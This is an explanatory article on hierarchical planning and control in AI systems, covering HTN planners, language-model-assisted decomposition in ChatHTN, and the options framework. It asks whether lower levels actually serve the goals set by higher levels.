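# Hierarchical planning and control in AI systems, and whether lower levels serve higher-level goals

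## What a hierarchy of goals is, and what can go wrong between its levels

Hierarchical planning and control is a way of organising an agent, human or artificial, so that one part decides what to bring about next and another works out how. For example, a woman who has to be at a wedding in another city by three in the afternoon might break the trip into stages: reach the station by nine, catch the 9:12 train, and take a tram to the hall. Her goal is to be at the wedding on time. Each stage is a subgoal, a state of affairs she wants because it brings her closer to that goal. She hires a taxi to reach the station, and the driver turns "the station by nine" into a route, and the route into thousands of small movements of the wheel and pedals.

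The traveller here is the upper level, which chooses subgoals, and the driver is the lower level, which acts to carry them out. The driver has a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. For example, the driver brakes at a red light and pulls out when there is a gap in the traffic. In current AI systems the policy is often a neural network, and nobody may be able to write the rule down. The traveller also has a policy, but for larger choices, such as taking the coach if the train is not running.

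Hierarchies can have more than two levels. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe a person whose high-level goal is to find happiness. Taking a holiday is somewhere below that goal, finding a good destination is below the holiday, and searching several websites for the right flight is at the bottom. They add that some subgoals are critical while others can fail without much harm, and that an agent has to keep replacing subgoals as circumstances change.

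### States, actions and rewards

Much of the research on machines that learn such behaviour describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the charge of the robot's battery, high or low. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, to return to the charger. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. A search that begins on a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α, while a search that begins on a low charge runs the battery flat with probability 1 − β. The reward is a number received after each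 step, here +1 for every can and −3 whenever somebody has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent's objective is to make the return as large as possible on average, where the return from time t is

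G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

If γ is 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts for nine tenths of its size, and the eleventh counts for about a third. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy from rewards alone, without telling the agent which action was right. The agent acts and receives rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, sorts these algorithms into two families. One estimates the return each action leads to and favours the action with the highest estimate. The other adjusts the policy directly in the direction that increases the return.

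This formalism does not fix how large an action is. In Sutton and Barto's example of driving, the actions could be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel, torques at the tyres, or choices of where to go. Their can-collecting robot has two levels. The learning agent only decides whether to search, wait or recharge, while other components handle navigation and move the arm. Those components are part of the learning agent's environment because it cannot change them at will. Sutton and Barto also point out that one agent's high-level decisions can form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. A hierarchy can therefore consist of two decision processes, one inside the other. The lower one then usually needs its own reward, often called a pseudo-reward, and someone has to decide what that reward is for.

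Researchers have built the division in several ways. In a hierarchical task network, a planner replaces an abstract task with more detailed ones until every remaining step is one the system can execute directly. The options framework packages a lower-level policy with the states where it may start and a rule for when it stops, so that an upper level can choose it as if it were one long action. In feudal, or manager-worker, reinforcement learning, one policy sets explicit subgoals for another and rewards it for reaching them. An orchestrator is a language-model agent that assigns subtasks in words to other language-model agents, called subagents. A flat agent, by contrast, has a single policy that chooses every action.

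### Attainment, service and separability

The question of whether a lower level is "faithful" to the level above it can mean any of three things, and the answers can differ. Attainment is whether the lower level achieves the subgoal it received. Service is whether what it does, and how, advances the higher goal behind that subgoal. Separability is whether the agent has a distinct upper level at all.

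A chess program can attain subgoals, such as capturing pieces, without serving the goal of winning. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a program for taking its opponent's pieces, because it might find a way to take them even if doing so loses the game. They conclude that the program should be rewarded only for winning. That advice is awkward for anyone building a hierarchy, because lower levels are attractive largely because they can learn from something more immediate than the final win.

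The taxi ride shows that a lower level can fail to serve the higher-level goal for different reasons. If the driver reaches the station at ten to nine but the railway is on strike, the driver did the job and the traveller chose the wrong subgoal. If the trains are running but the driver took an expensive toll road to arrive on time, and the traveller can no longer afford her ticket, the subgoal was sound and the problem was how the driver achieved it. Choosing better subgoals at the higher level would address the first failure, while the second needs a fuller instruction or a driver who knows what the trip is for.

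It is just as common for a lower level to serve the higher goal without reaching its own subgoal. Suppose the road to the station is closed, so the driver takes the traveller to a suburban stop where the same train calls twenty minutes later. She never reaches the station she named, but she still gets to the wedding. In Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, a manager rewards the level below for reaching its subgoal even if this does nothing for the manager's own goal, and withholds the reward when the subgoal is missed even if the manager's goal is achieved anyway. The driver would get no reward under this rule. That looks perverse in a single case, but the rule lets the lower level learn to carry out instructions while the upper level is still bad at choosing them.

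Engineers had divided responsibility in a similar way long before that. Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, wrote that because the higher level is responsible for choosing the best goals, the lower level "may not even know the criterion of optimality". Such a lower level can check whether it has reached its target, but not whether the target was worth reaching or whether some side effect of its method has undone the benefit.

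A subgoal can also stop serving its goal when neither has changed. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if actions in pursuit of one contribute to the other, misaligned if such actions put the other in jeopardy, and irrelevant if they make no difference. In their running example, a delivery company gives a driver a truckload of goods to deliver. If bad weather closes the road, this subgoal may no longer fit the company's aims, because the goods cannot arrive at an acceptable time and cost. The company then has to send the goods another way, delay them or cancel the delivery. So a subgoal needs checking again after it is set, because a test under one set of conditions does not establish that it will serve its goal under others.

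Separability concerns whether one thing sets a subgoal and another receives it, which attainment and service both presuppose. In the taxi these are two people, so the separation is clear. A system that engineers have built in levels has at least a component labelled "upper level". A flat agent has no such component, yet it may behave as if it were following a long plan. Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent has separate levels because, as Klissarov and colleagues note, the best possible policy for a task can always take the form of primitive actions alone, without a hierarchy.

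Observing that an agent seems to have a goal doesn't help much either. Chin and colleagues are willing to attribute goals based on behaviour. They hold that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, though the field never explicitly set itself that goal. This is a reasonable way to talk about large, loosely organised groups, but a goal in this sense need not be located in any particular part of the system, where somebody could read or replace it.

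### What a division between people and machines assumes

The answers matter for the attractive and fairly common idea that people should decide the strategy and leave the execution to machines. This assumes that people can tell the two levels apart and that the lower level serves the goals it receives from the higher one. If the first assumption is false, a person may believe she controls the strategy when she has given only the opening instruction and the machine is making the longer-range choices. If the second is false, she does control the strategy, but the machine's execution of it doesn't get her what she wanted.

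The second assumption is central to Chin and colleagues' account of control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and one of their conditions for it is that any subsystem's goals be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. The delivery company in their example can be in control without deciding how its drivers steer or take out the parcels, as long as the drivers' goals agree with its own where the two meet. It secures this agreement largely through indirect means, such as constraints and incentives. One incentive is a bonus for reaching a delivery target. The bonus rewards drivers for reaching the target, and the company has to hope that they also serve its goals in doing so.

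They also describe a drawback of rules that enforce alignment, which is that they tend to narrow the range of responses open to the lower level. A driver who will go only to the named station is easy to supervise but of little use when the road is closed. The argument is conceptual and draws mostly on human organisations, where a dispatcher can phone a driver and both know what a parcel is. It establishes what a division of labour between people and machines would require, but only experiments can show whether any AI system meets those requirements.

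### Time scale, abstraction and authority

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon observed that "hierarchy" had generally meant an arrangement of bosses and subordinates. He widened it to cover any system composed of subsystems that have subsystems in turn, whether or not any of them gives orders. The word "level" has also caused some confusion. *Engineering hierarchical complex systems* (2012), a work on simulating factories, lists among its possible meanings both an extent in space and time and a position in a hierarchy of decisions. In AI systems, one level may be higher than another in three distinct senses. Its decisions may cover a longer time, it may describe things in less detail, or it may be able to give instructions that the other level has to follow.

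Often all three go together. Findeisen describes the control of a water supply with many reservoirs. The top layer plans a year ahead, and to keep the calculation manageable it leaves out the small and medium reservoirs or lumps them into one. The middle layer plans a month ahead in more detail. The lowest layer plans a day ahead and sets the outflow from each reservoir. Each layer sets the state of the water that the layer below must reach by the end of its own, shorter period. The layer that plans furthest ahead therefore uses the least detail and sets targets that constrain the others.

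Abstraction, time scale and authority do not always go together. NOAH, an early planning program described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, stored a single plan at several levels of detail and used it to guide a person through a task, with coarser or finer requests depending on the person's competence. "Change the wheel" is more abstract than "loosen the nuts", but neither has authority over the other. A quick decision can also override a slow one, as when a passenger pulls the emergency brake and disrupts a timetable that took months to prepare. *Practopoiesis* (2014), a theory of biological organisation, gives a company's chief executive as an example of a most powerful decision-maker who does not occupy the highest level in every sense.

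The level of a decision also depends on whose point of view one takes and on the circumstances. Chin and colleagues use a common management scheme in which strategic decisions are long-term and abstract, operational ones are routine and concrete, and tactical ones lie between. Hiring one driver is operational for the delivery company, but taking the job may be strategic for the driver. Finding food is operational in normal times and becomes strategic in a crisis.

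These distinctions affect what it would mean for people to keep the upper level. A person who approves or rejects each step a machine proposes has authority, since nothing happens without her consent. But she exercises it over short, detailed decisions one at a time, and the machine may make all the choices that span months and tie the steps together. She is at the top of the hierarchy in authority, but at the bottom in time span and level of abstraction.

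## How hierarchical task networks break a task into subtasks

The hierarchical task network (HTN) is the most explicit of the designs that divide an agent into levels. People write down in advance every way an abstract task may be split into more detailed ones, and a program called a planner searches for a combination that works. The idea dates from the 1970s. An early example was NOAH, the program that guided a person through a task in coarser or finer steps.

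### Tasks, methods and networks

An HTN planner describes the world as a set of simple facts, such as "the traveller is at home". A primitive task, such as boarding a train, is one the agent can carry out directly through an action. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. A compound task, such as travelling to a wedding, has no action of its own, so the planner has to break it into smaller tasks. It does this with a method, which specifies the compound task, the subtasks that may replace it and, in most systems, the conditions under which the method applies.

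A task network is a set of tasks together with constraints on them. The most common is an ordering constraint, written n₁ ≺ n₂, which means task n₁ must come before task n₂. If the traveller also has to wrap a present, the network might require her to wrap it before the ceremony but leave open whether she does so at home or on the train. Erol, Hendler and Nau's *UMCP* also allows constraints on facts, such as a requirement that the traveller keep her ticket from the moment she buys it until she boards. Replacing a compound task with the subtasks of a method is called a refinement.

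Compound tasks can express things that a description of the desired result cannot. Erol and colleagues distinguish building a house from having one, since someone who buys a house has one without having built it. A round trip to New York is even harder to describe by its result, because the traveller ends up where she began.

### A journey worked through

Take the wedding traveller again. She is at home with €40. She can take a taxi to the station for €15 or a bus for €3. At the station she can buy a train ticket for €30, and with a ticket she can board the train. At the other end she can ride a tram to the hall for €2. The planner has four methods, each with its subtasks in a fixed order:

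- To travel to the wedding, get to the station, take the train and ride the tram.
- To get to the station, take the taxi.
- To get to the station, take the bus.
- To take the train, buy a ticket and board.

The planner deals with tasks in the order the person following the plan will carry them out, so it can always work out where she would be and how much money she would have left.

| Step | Tasks still to do | Place and cash | What the planner does |
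|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | travel to the wedding | home, €40 | replaces the task with its three subtasks |
| 2 | get to the station; take the train; ride the tram | home, €40 | tries the taxi method |
| 3 | take the taxi; take the train; ride the tram | home, €40 | adds the taxi to the plan |
| 4 | take the train; ride the tram | station, €25 | replaces "take the train" with its two subtasks |
| 5 | buy a ticket; board; ride the tram | station, €25 | fails, because the ticket costs €30 |
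| 6 | get to the station; take the train; ride the tram | home, €40 | returns to the choice at step 2 and tries the bus method |
| 7 | take the bus; take the train; ride the tram | home, €40 | adds the bus to the plan |
| 8 | take the train; ride the tram | station, €37 | replaces "take the train" with its two subtasks |
| 9 | buy a ticket; board; ride the tram | station, €37 | adds all three actions to the plan |
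| 10 | none | hall, €5 | returns the plan |

The result is a list of four executable actions: take the bus, buy a ticket, board the train, ride the tram. Going back to an earlier choice, as at step 6, is called backtracking. The taxi would have reached the station, but it left too little money for a later subtask. Many HTN planners have components called critics that check for such conflicts before the plan is fully detailed. A critic that added up the fares would have ruled out the taxi at step 2.

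### What a sound planner guarantees

*An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) gives three conditions for a solution: it must be a refinement of the initial task, contain only primitive tasks, and have an order in which the agent can execute them. A planner is sound if every plan it returns meets these conditions. Erol and colleagues proved that their planner, UMCP, is both sound and complete. Completeness means that if the planner reports failure, no solution exists.

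The planner may never report failure, however, because plan existence is undecidable in general. No algorithm can determine for every HTN problem whether it has a solution. A method can contain the task it decomposes, and the subtasks of different methods can interleave, so there may be no limit to how far the planner has to expand the tasks before it finds a plan.

A plan's soundness also depends on the methods. Suppose the traveller's cousin offers her a free lift to the hall, and the planner has an action for accepting it. That action alone would get her to the wedding, but it is not a solution, because no method for travelling to the wedding includes it and the planner may not insert actions that no method calls for. Bercher and Höller present this as the main difference from classical planning, where any executable sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution. The restriction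 is often useful because it lets experts build in procedures they trust and exclude plans that reach the right result in an unacceptable way.

A more serious limitation is that the planner will follow a method even if the person who wrote it left out the point of the task. Suppose the traveller is meant to arrive by three o'clock with a present, but the methods mention neither the deadline nor the present. The planner may then return a plan that gets her there at five without the present. It is still sound, because the plan is executable and follows from the methods. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, point out that in standard HTN planning the methods define what a compound task means. The planner therefore has no separate standard by which a method could be wrong. Once there is a plan, it will almost always attain the task as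 defined, but whether it serves the task's purpose depends on whether the people who wrote the methods thought of everything that mattered.

### When an abstract plan has no detailed version

Backtracking added only a few steps to the traveller's planning, but in larger problems it can take up all the computation that abstract planning saves. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes the condition under which a planner never has to backtrack from one level to another. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one whenever the problem has a detailed solution.

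Their work mainly concerns hierarchies in the style of ABSTRIPS, a planner that made problems more abstract by ignoring some preconditions of actions. Suppose the abstract level ignores money. Going by taxi, train and tram is then a valid abstract solution, and so is going by bus, train and tram. Only the bus plan remains valid when money is considered again, so this hierarchy lacks the property.

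Few hierarchies in practice have it. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, therefore built a model in which a planner can refine each abstract solution with probability p, independently of the others. The property corresponds to p = 1. The search forms a tree with the most abstract level, n, at the top and complete detailed plans at level 0. Each solution has B possible refinements at the level below. To refine a solution, the planner fills a gap at each of its steps with k new actions. If there are b actions to choose from at every point, filling one gap takes work on the order of b^k. A solution at level i has k^(n−i) gaps, which gives

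cost of refining a solution at level i = k^(n−i) · b^k

For example, if k = 3, n = 3 and b = 2, the final plan is 27 actions long, and a direct search for it could take on the order of 2²⁷ steps, or about 134 million. If p = 1, the planner refines one solution at each of three levels, taking 8, 24 and 72 steps, or 104 in total.

When p is below 1, the planner also searches dead ends. At p = 0.9, a single chain of three refinements succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Conditioning on the existence of a solution raises this figure somewhat. The effort a dead end takes depends largely on pB, the average number of a solution's possible refinements that the planner can refine further. If B = 10 and p = 0.05, a dead end that starts two levels above the final plan takes about 60 units to search, because most of its branches stop at once. If p rises to 0.5, the same dead end takes 384 units, more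 than three times as many as the whole search at p = 1.

Bacchus and Yang (1992) report in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* that abstraction speeds up search considerably if p is very low or very high, but not reliably in between. When p is very low, the planner quickly finds out that an abstract plan will fail, and when p is very high, few abstract plans fail. In between, many fail, and the planner may have to work out a good deal of detail before each one does. For values of p between 1/B and 1, the extra work grows roughly as (pB)^(n−1), so adding more levels can make the search slower.

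The low range is of little practical use because B is usually large, so p would have to be close to zero. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments, abstraction made planning more efficient only in hierarchies where most abstract solutions were refinable, and it sometimes made planning less efficient in other hierarchies. They also found that planning is usually more efficient when the chance of successful refinement rises towards the detailed levels, because the planner then wastes less effort on plans that fail late in refinement. For the traveller, this means adding up the fares before looking for the bus stop.

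The model applies only if the planner can fill each gap separately. It can't do so for the journey, because the taxi and the ticket must both be paid for from the same €40. If r gaps interact, the planner has to solve them together, which takes on the order of b^(rk) search steps. With the numbers above, the search grows from 24 steps for three separate gaps to 512 for three interacting ones. A hierarchy is therefore most useful when its subtasks interact little, which is also when a lower level can safely ignore the rest of the plan.

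### Who makes the choices that a plan leaves open

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe avoided backtracking between levels by giving abstract actions an "angelic" semantics, in which each action stands for the set of states that at least one of its refinements can reach. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis on this approach, illustrates the need for it with the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. A planner therefore needs to establish that a high-level plan works before it considers the details.

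For the traveller, "get to the station" can lead to two states. She is at the station with €25 if she takes the taxi or €37 if she takes the bus. She can't take the train with €25, but with €37 she can, and she reaches the other city with €7 left. The tram then takes her to the hall, leaving her with €5. Since the final set of reachable states includes one in which she is at the wedding, the planner can commit to the abstract plan before choosing between the taxi and the bus. It then works backwards from the hall to find the choice that leads there. It never has to abandon the abstract plan, because a state belongs to the set only if some refinement reaches it.

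The planner can use two approximations of these sets instead of computing them exactly. The lower one contains only states that some refinement definitely reaches, while the upper one contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the lower set includes a goal state, the plan works. If the upper set includes none, the planner can discard the plan. Otherwise it has to refine the plan and test it again. The thesis also adds bounds on the cost of plans. Its algorithm can find the best solutions that the hierarchy can express, called hierarchically optimal solutions, exponentially faster than earlier algorithms.

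The semantics is called angelic because it assumes that whoever settles the open choices will do so in the planner's interest. This is reasonable if the planner picks the refinement itself, but it may be false if the upper level hands the abstract action to someone else. Suppose the traveller asks an assistant to get her to the station, and the assistant, who doesn't know the price of the train ticket, books the taxi. The assistant has done as asked, but the traveller has only €25 left and can't afford the train.

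Let R be the set of states that the instruction permits, here the station with €25 or with €37. Let G be the set of states from which the rest of the plan succeeds, here only the station with €37. If the planner chooses among the states in R, then R and G need only one state in common. If a different policy chooses, the plan is safe only if every state in R is also in G. The traveller's plan is therefore safe only if the planner chooses, because the station with €25 is in R but not in G.

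Researchers make a similar distinction for actions whose outcome depends on chance. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, calls a policy a solution if at least one execution of it ends at a goal, and safe if the goal remains reachable from every state that may arise along the way. An assistant, unlike a random process, may habitually choose the cheapest route, in which case the plan will work even though the instruction permits the taxi. But relying on that habit requires evidence about how the assistant behaves, which the planner's proof that a good refinement exists does not provide.

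The traveller could add to the instruction that she must reach the station with at least €32, enough for the ticket and the tram. Every permitted outcome is then acceptable, but she has to know enough about the later steps to work out the figure. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, study a more general solution. They pair a high-level description of an agent's actions with a low-level one and map each high-level action to a program of low-level actions. In their delivery-service example, delivering a shipment means unloading it and then getting a signature. The high-level description is a sound abstraction if the two descriptions correspond closely enough that every high-level plan has a low-level execution with the same result. A planner can then choose how to refine each action separately, without backtracking.

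This requires all the refinements of an action to lead to the same result in the high-level description. The delivery service meets the requirement partly by choosing its concepts well. At the high level, priority shipments aren't allowed to take a certain route. A road on this route is unsuitable for express shipments and in bad weather, and the mapping counts a shipment as priority exactly when it is express or the weather is bad. If the refinements of an action lead to different high-level results, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest either making the high-level description coarser or splitting the action. A coarser description doesn't help the traveller, because it must still include whether she can afford her ticket. She would have to split "get to the station" into going by taxi and going by bus, and then make the choice she wanted to delegate.

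### Language models that propose decompositions

Writing methods by hand takes much expert time, and an HTN planner fails if it lacks a method it needs. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, use a language model to fill such gaps. Their planner follows hand-written methods where these work and otherwise queries ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks. A compound task is normally defined only by its methods, so they declare preconditions and effects for each compound task. For example, the declared effect of transporting a package is that the package is at its destination.

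The planner then simulates the proposed actions in order and rejects the proposal if any precondition fails. It also places a "verifier task" immediately after the subtasks, an action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the compound task's declared effects. If one of those effects is missing, the verifier task cannot execute and the planner backtracks. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also place verifier tasks after hand-written methods, because methods that gave correct plans on their own sometimes stopped doing so when combined with ChatGPT's proposals.

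With these checks, ChatHTN is sound, meaning that any plan it returns achieves the declared effects of the tasks it received. In tests on package delivery, housework, and search and rescue, the team removed methods and gave the planner up to five attempts at each problem. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed a sequence of actions, and the verifier tasks caught the error. The planner needed four attempts to find a plan when it had no methods for the top-level delivery task, while most of the simpler tasks took one attempt. The tests used GPT-4-turbo, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current models would succeed, but the checks cover the same declared effects whichever model is used.

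The check covers only the preconditions of every action and the declared effects of every compound task at the moment when its subtasks end. For example, a proposal to take the taxi passes the verifier task for "get to the station" because the traveller is at the station. The planner rejects it only when she can't afford a ticket, and would never reject it if the author had left money out of the model. If the only declared effect of a round trip to New York is that the traveller is at home, staying at home passes. The check also applies only to the plan, and language-model agents sometimes depart from their plans.

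Declared effects thus change what makes a plan sound. A standard HTN plan must follow a procedure that a person wrote, whatever its result. In ChatHTN, the plan must produce the results that a person declared, and the language model may supply the procedure where methods are missing. Neither approach checks requirements that the person forgot to write down.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended ChatHTN so that it learns from successful proposals. The program works backwards from the declared effects to find what must be true at the start, and replaces particular names with variables. A plan for rescuing Maria from one place becomes a method for rescuing anyone from anywhere that meets the conditions. With this extension, the planner made fewer queries to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems as before. But the learned methods were fixed sequences of actions, so an example with two survivors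 at a location produced a method for rescuing exactly two.

A later version also accepts proposals that contain compound tasks, and it suffers from the kind of backtracking that Bacchus and Yang analysed. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, report that the language model occasionally makes proposals that are "locally valid but globally flawed". Such a proposal can pass its own check and lead to a dead end much later. The planner cannot identify which earlier proposal caused the dead end, so it backs up one step at a time and queries the model again as it goes.

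This planner failed on medium and large problems in two of four domains when it started with no methods and was limited to 30 prompts. One of those domains, Mystery, has the same logic as a package-delivery domain that the planner could handle, but replaces the usual vocabulary with random words. This suggests that the quality of the proposals depended partly on familiar names. Xu and Muñoz-Avila got better results by first having the model solve very small problems, checking its solutions, and letting the planner learn methods from them that it could reuse on larger problems. Training problems chosen by a human expert worked better still, and after learning from them the planner needed no further queries to the model.

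Some systems check less than this. *SAGE* (2026) describes a language-model planner for household tasks that works without a classical planner. Rules check each action's preconditions against a symbolic state with only five fields: arrived, found, holding, opened and on. None of these fields records whether a cup is full, so the rules can't reject a plan that turns a full cup upside down over the carpet.

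## How the options framework hands over control and takes it back

An HTN planner chooses every action before the traveller leaves home. If the lower level is instead a policy that reacts to events as they happen, something has to determine when the policy may start and when it should stop. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) includes both conditions in its definition of an option.

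### The three parts of an option

An option has three parts. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The internal policy π gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs. The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives there. For example, a robot may have an option for docking with its battery charger. The option can start wherever the charger is in sight, steers the robot towards it, and stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. An option can therefore hand control back without succeeding. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step.

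Sutton and colleagues' main example is a grid of four rooms, each with two doorways into neighbouring rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. Each room has two options, one for each doorway. For example, the option for a room's east doorway may start in any cell of the room or in the room's other doorway. Its policy follows a shortest path to the east doorway while avoiding the other one. The option ends as soon as a move leaves the agent outside the room, and the doorways count as outside. If a random move takes the agent into the wrong doorway, the option ends there without reaching its subgoal.

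These options serve some goals much better than others. When the goal was in a doorway, a planner that used only the eight doorway options had accurate values for every cell after two rounds of calculation. With single moves, two rounds covered only the cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not reach it, however reliably they worked, because they all end in doorways, so the planner also needed single moves for the last stretch.

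### Choosing among options

The upper level is a second policy, the policy over options, which picks an option that may start in the current state, waits until it stops, and picks again. One option may last two steps and the next twenty, so these decisions are unevenly spaced in time. Sutton and colleagues show that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each followed until it stops, forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. An option's starting state is enough to predict where and when it will end, but partway through, the agent's next move depends on which option is running as well as on the current state.

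The value of an option is the return the agent can expect if it starts the option now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one choice through the values of the choices that follow:

Q(s, o) = r(s, o) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, o) · max_{o′} Q(s′, o′)

Here Q(s, o) is the value of starting option o in state s. The term r(s, o) is the expected discounted reward the agent collects while the option runs. The sum covers every state s′ in which the option might stop, and max_{o′} Q(s′, o′) is the value of the best option that can start there. The weight p(s′ | s, o) combines the chance of stopping in s′ with the discount for the time it takes. If the option stops in s′ after k steps with probability P(s′, k), then

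p(s′ | s, o) = Σ_k γ^k · P(s′, k)

Suppose a doorway option takes three steps half the time and five steps otherwise, the agent collects no reward on the way, and the best option from the doorway is worth 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the expected discount is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.66, so the doorway option is worth about 0.53. The upper level can compare this value with that of the other doorway option without considering individual steps.

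If the planner correctly predicts where each option ends and how much reward it yields, the resulting policy achieves the value the planner computed. This is the best value available with the given options (hierarchical optimality), but it may be well below what the agent could achieve by choosing every action itself.

### Taking control back

So far the upper level has had to wait for an option to stop. In the taxi example, a traveller who hears on the radio that the trains are on strike would still ride all the way to the station. Sutton and colleagues let the upper level interrupt an option. At every step it compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option, with V(s), the value of choosing again from the same state. If continuing is worth less, it ends the option and chooses again.

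Interruption provably never makes the policy worse. Let μ be the original policy over options and μ′ the same policy with interruptions. Then V^{μ′}(s) ≥ V^{μ}(s) in every state s, and the inequality is strict if the agent has some chance of interrupting an option after starting from s. The proof first considers a single interruption, after which the agent follows μ again. The agent interrupts only when choosing a new option has a higher value than continuing the current one, so the interruption increases the expected return. The same argument then applies to each later interruption.

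The theorem requires a fixed policy μ whose choices depend only on the current state. Q and V must be the true values under that policy, and the agent may interrupt only where Q^{μ}(s, o) < V^{μ}(s). It doesn't have to interrupt at every such point, so it can gain even if it knows only some of the values.

In one demonstration, the agent had to cross an open area using seven options, each of which led straight to a landmark. Following every option to its end took 600 steps. When the agent could interrupt an option before it finished, it cut the corners between landmarks and took 474 steps. The best possible route took 425. Interruption meant that the agent attained fewer of its subgoals but reached its overall goal sooner.

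With interruption, the upper level makes long-range decisions and also checks at every step whether the current option is still worth continuing. In the extreme case, it chooses again at every step, and no option runs for longer than one step. Sutton and colleagues point out that long options can still be useful then, because the planner can use predictions of where they lead to compute values faster.

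### Learning options from the task reward

People designed the doorway options by hand. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) introduced a method for learning options while learning the task. The designer chooses the number of options but supplies no subgoals or pseudo-rewards. Any option can start in any state. The agent learns each option's internal policy and termination condition, along with the policy over options, from the reward for the whole task. The "critic" estimates values, which the algorithm uses to improve the other components.

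The internal policies change in whatever direction raises the expected return of the whole task. The rule for the termination conditions is a gradual version of interruption. It uses the option's advantage,

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

which is positive if continuing is worth more than choosing afresh. A positive advantage makes the option less likely to stop in that state in future, and a negative one makes it more likely to stop. The method remains in use. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, applies the same rule to networks that send each input to a few of many specialised parts.

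An option learned in this way has no subgoal, so it can be judged only by how well the whole task goes, not by whether it reached a particular state. In a version of the four-rooms task, Bacon and colleagues found that their learned options were more likely to stop near doorways. An option that stops halfway across the room has still not failed, even if an observer would describe it as "going to the doorway", because reaching the doorway was never its goal.

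The agent trains every part of every option to serve the whole task, so a lower level doesn't earn its pseudo-reward at the expense of the goal. This also removes the instruction that a person could have checked or changed. The upper level can choose between option 3 and option 4, but training determines what each one is for.

In an early test of the option-critic agent, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room after 1,000 episodes. The agent recovered faster than two flat agents, on average over 350 runs. In three of four Atari games, an agent with eight learned options beat the published scores of a well-known flat agent. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one mainly for going up and the other for going down.

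### Options that shrink and options that take over

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes two ways that learned options tend to degenerate. In one, every option stops after a single step, which makes it no different from an ordinary action. In the other, one option never stops, so the agent uses a single policy for the entire task. In both cases, the system works as a flat agent even though it was designed with two levels.

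The first collapse follows from the training rule. If V(s) is the value of the best available option, no option can be worth more than V(s), so the advantage is never positive, and training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) also note in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the estimates during learning is enough to make another option briefly look better. The task reward gives no incentive to keep options running longer, because a policy made of single actions can already be optimal.

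Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding 0.01 to the advantage. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this margin as a deliberation cost. Choosing an option takes more computation than following one, so they gave the agent a penalty of η whenever it stopped an option. The termination rule then uses A(s, o) + η, and an option tends to continue unless the alternative is better by more than η. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ at 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step, and about a ninth of η for one that continues nine times out of ten.

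Without the cost, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100% in the Atari experiments. With it, an agent playing Amidar, a game about covering the lines of a grid, kept each option for long stretches and switched mainly at intersections, where it could choose a direction. In one version of the method, raising the cost, η, from 0 to 0.02 increased the score in the game Asterix from 1,950 to 5,400, but raising it to 0.03 reduced the score to 3,000. A given cost also has less effect in a game with large rewards.

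Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, had a similar difficulty with simulated robots. They had to set the cost by hand, and performance did not improve steadily as they raised it. On the standard movement tasks, one of their two options helped the robot gain momentum at the start and then never ran again, which is close to the second collapse. On a custom task where a hopping robot had to get past slippery blocks, the agent used both options to cross a block, and only agents with options solved the task.

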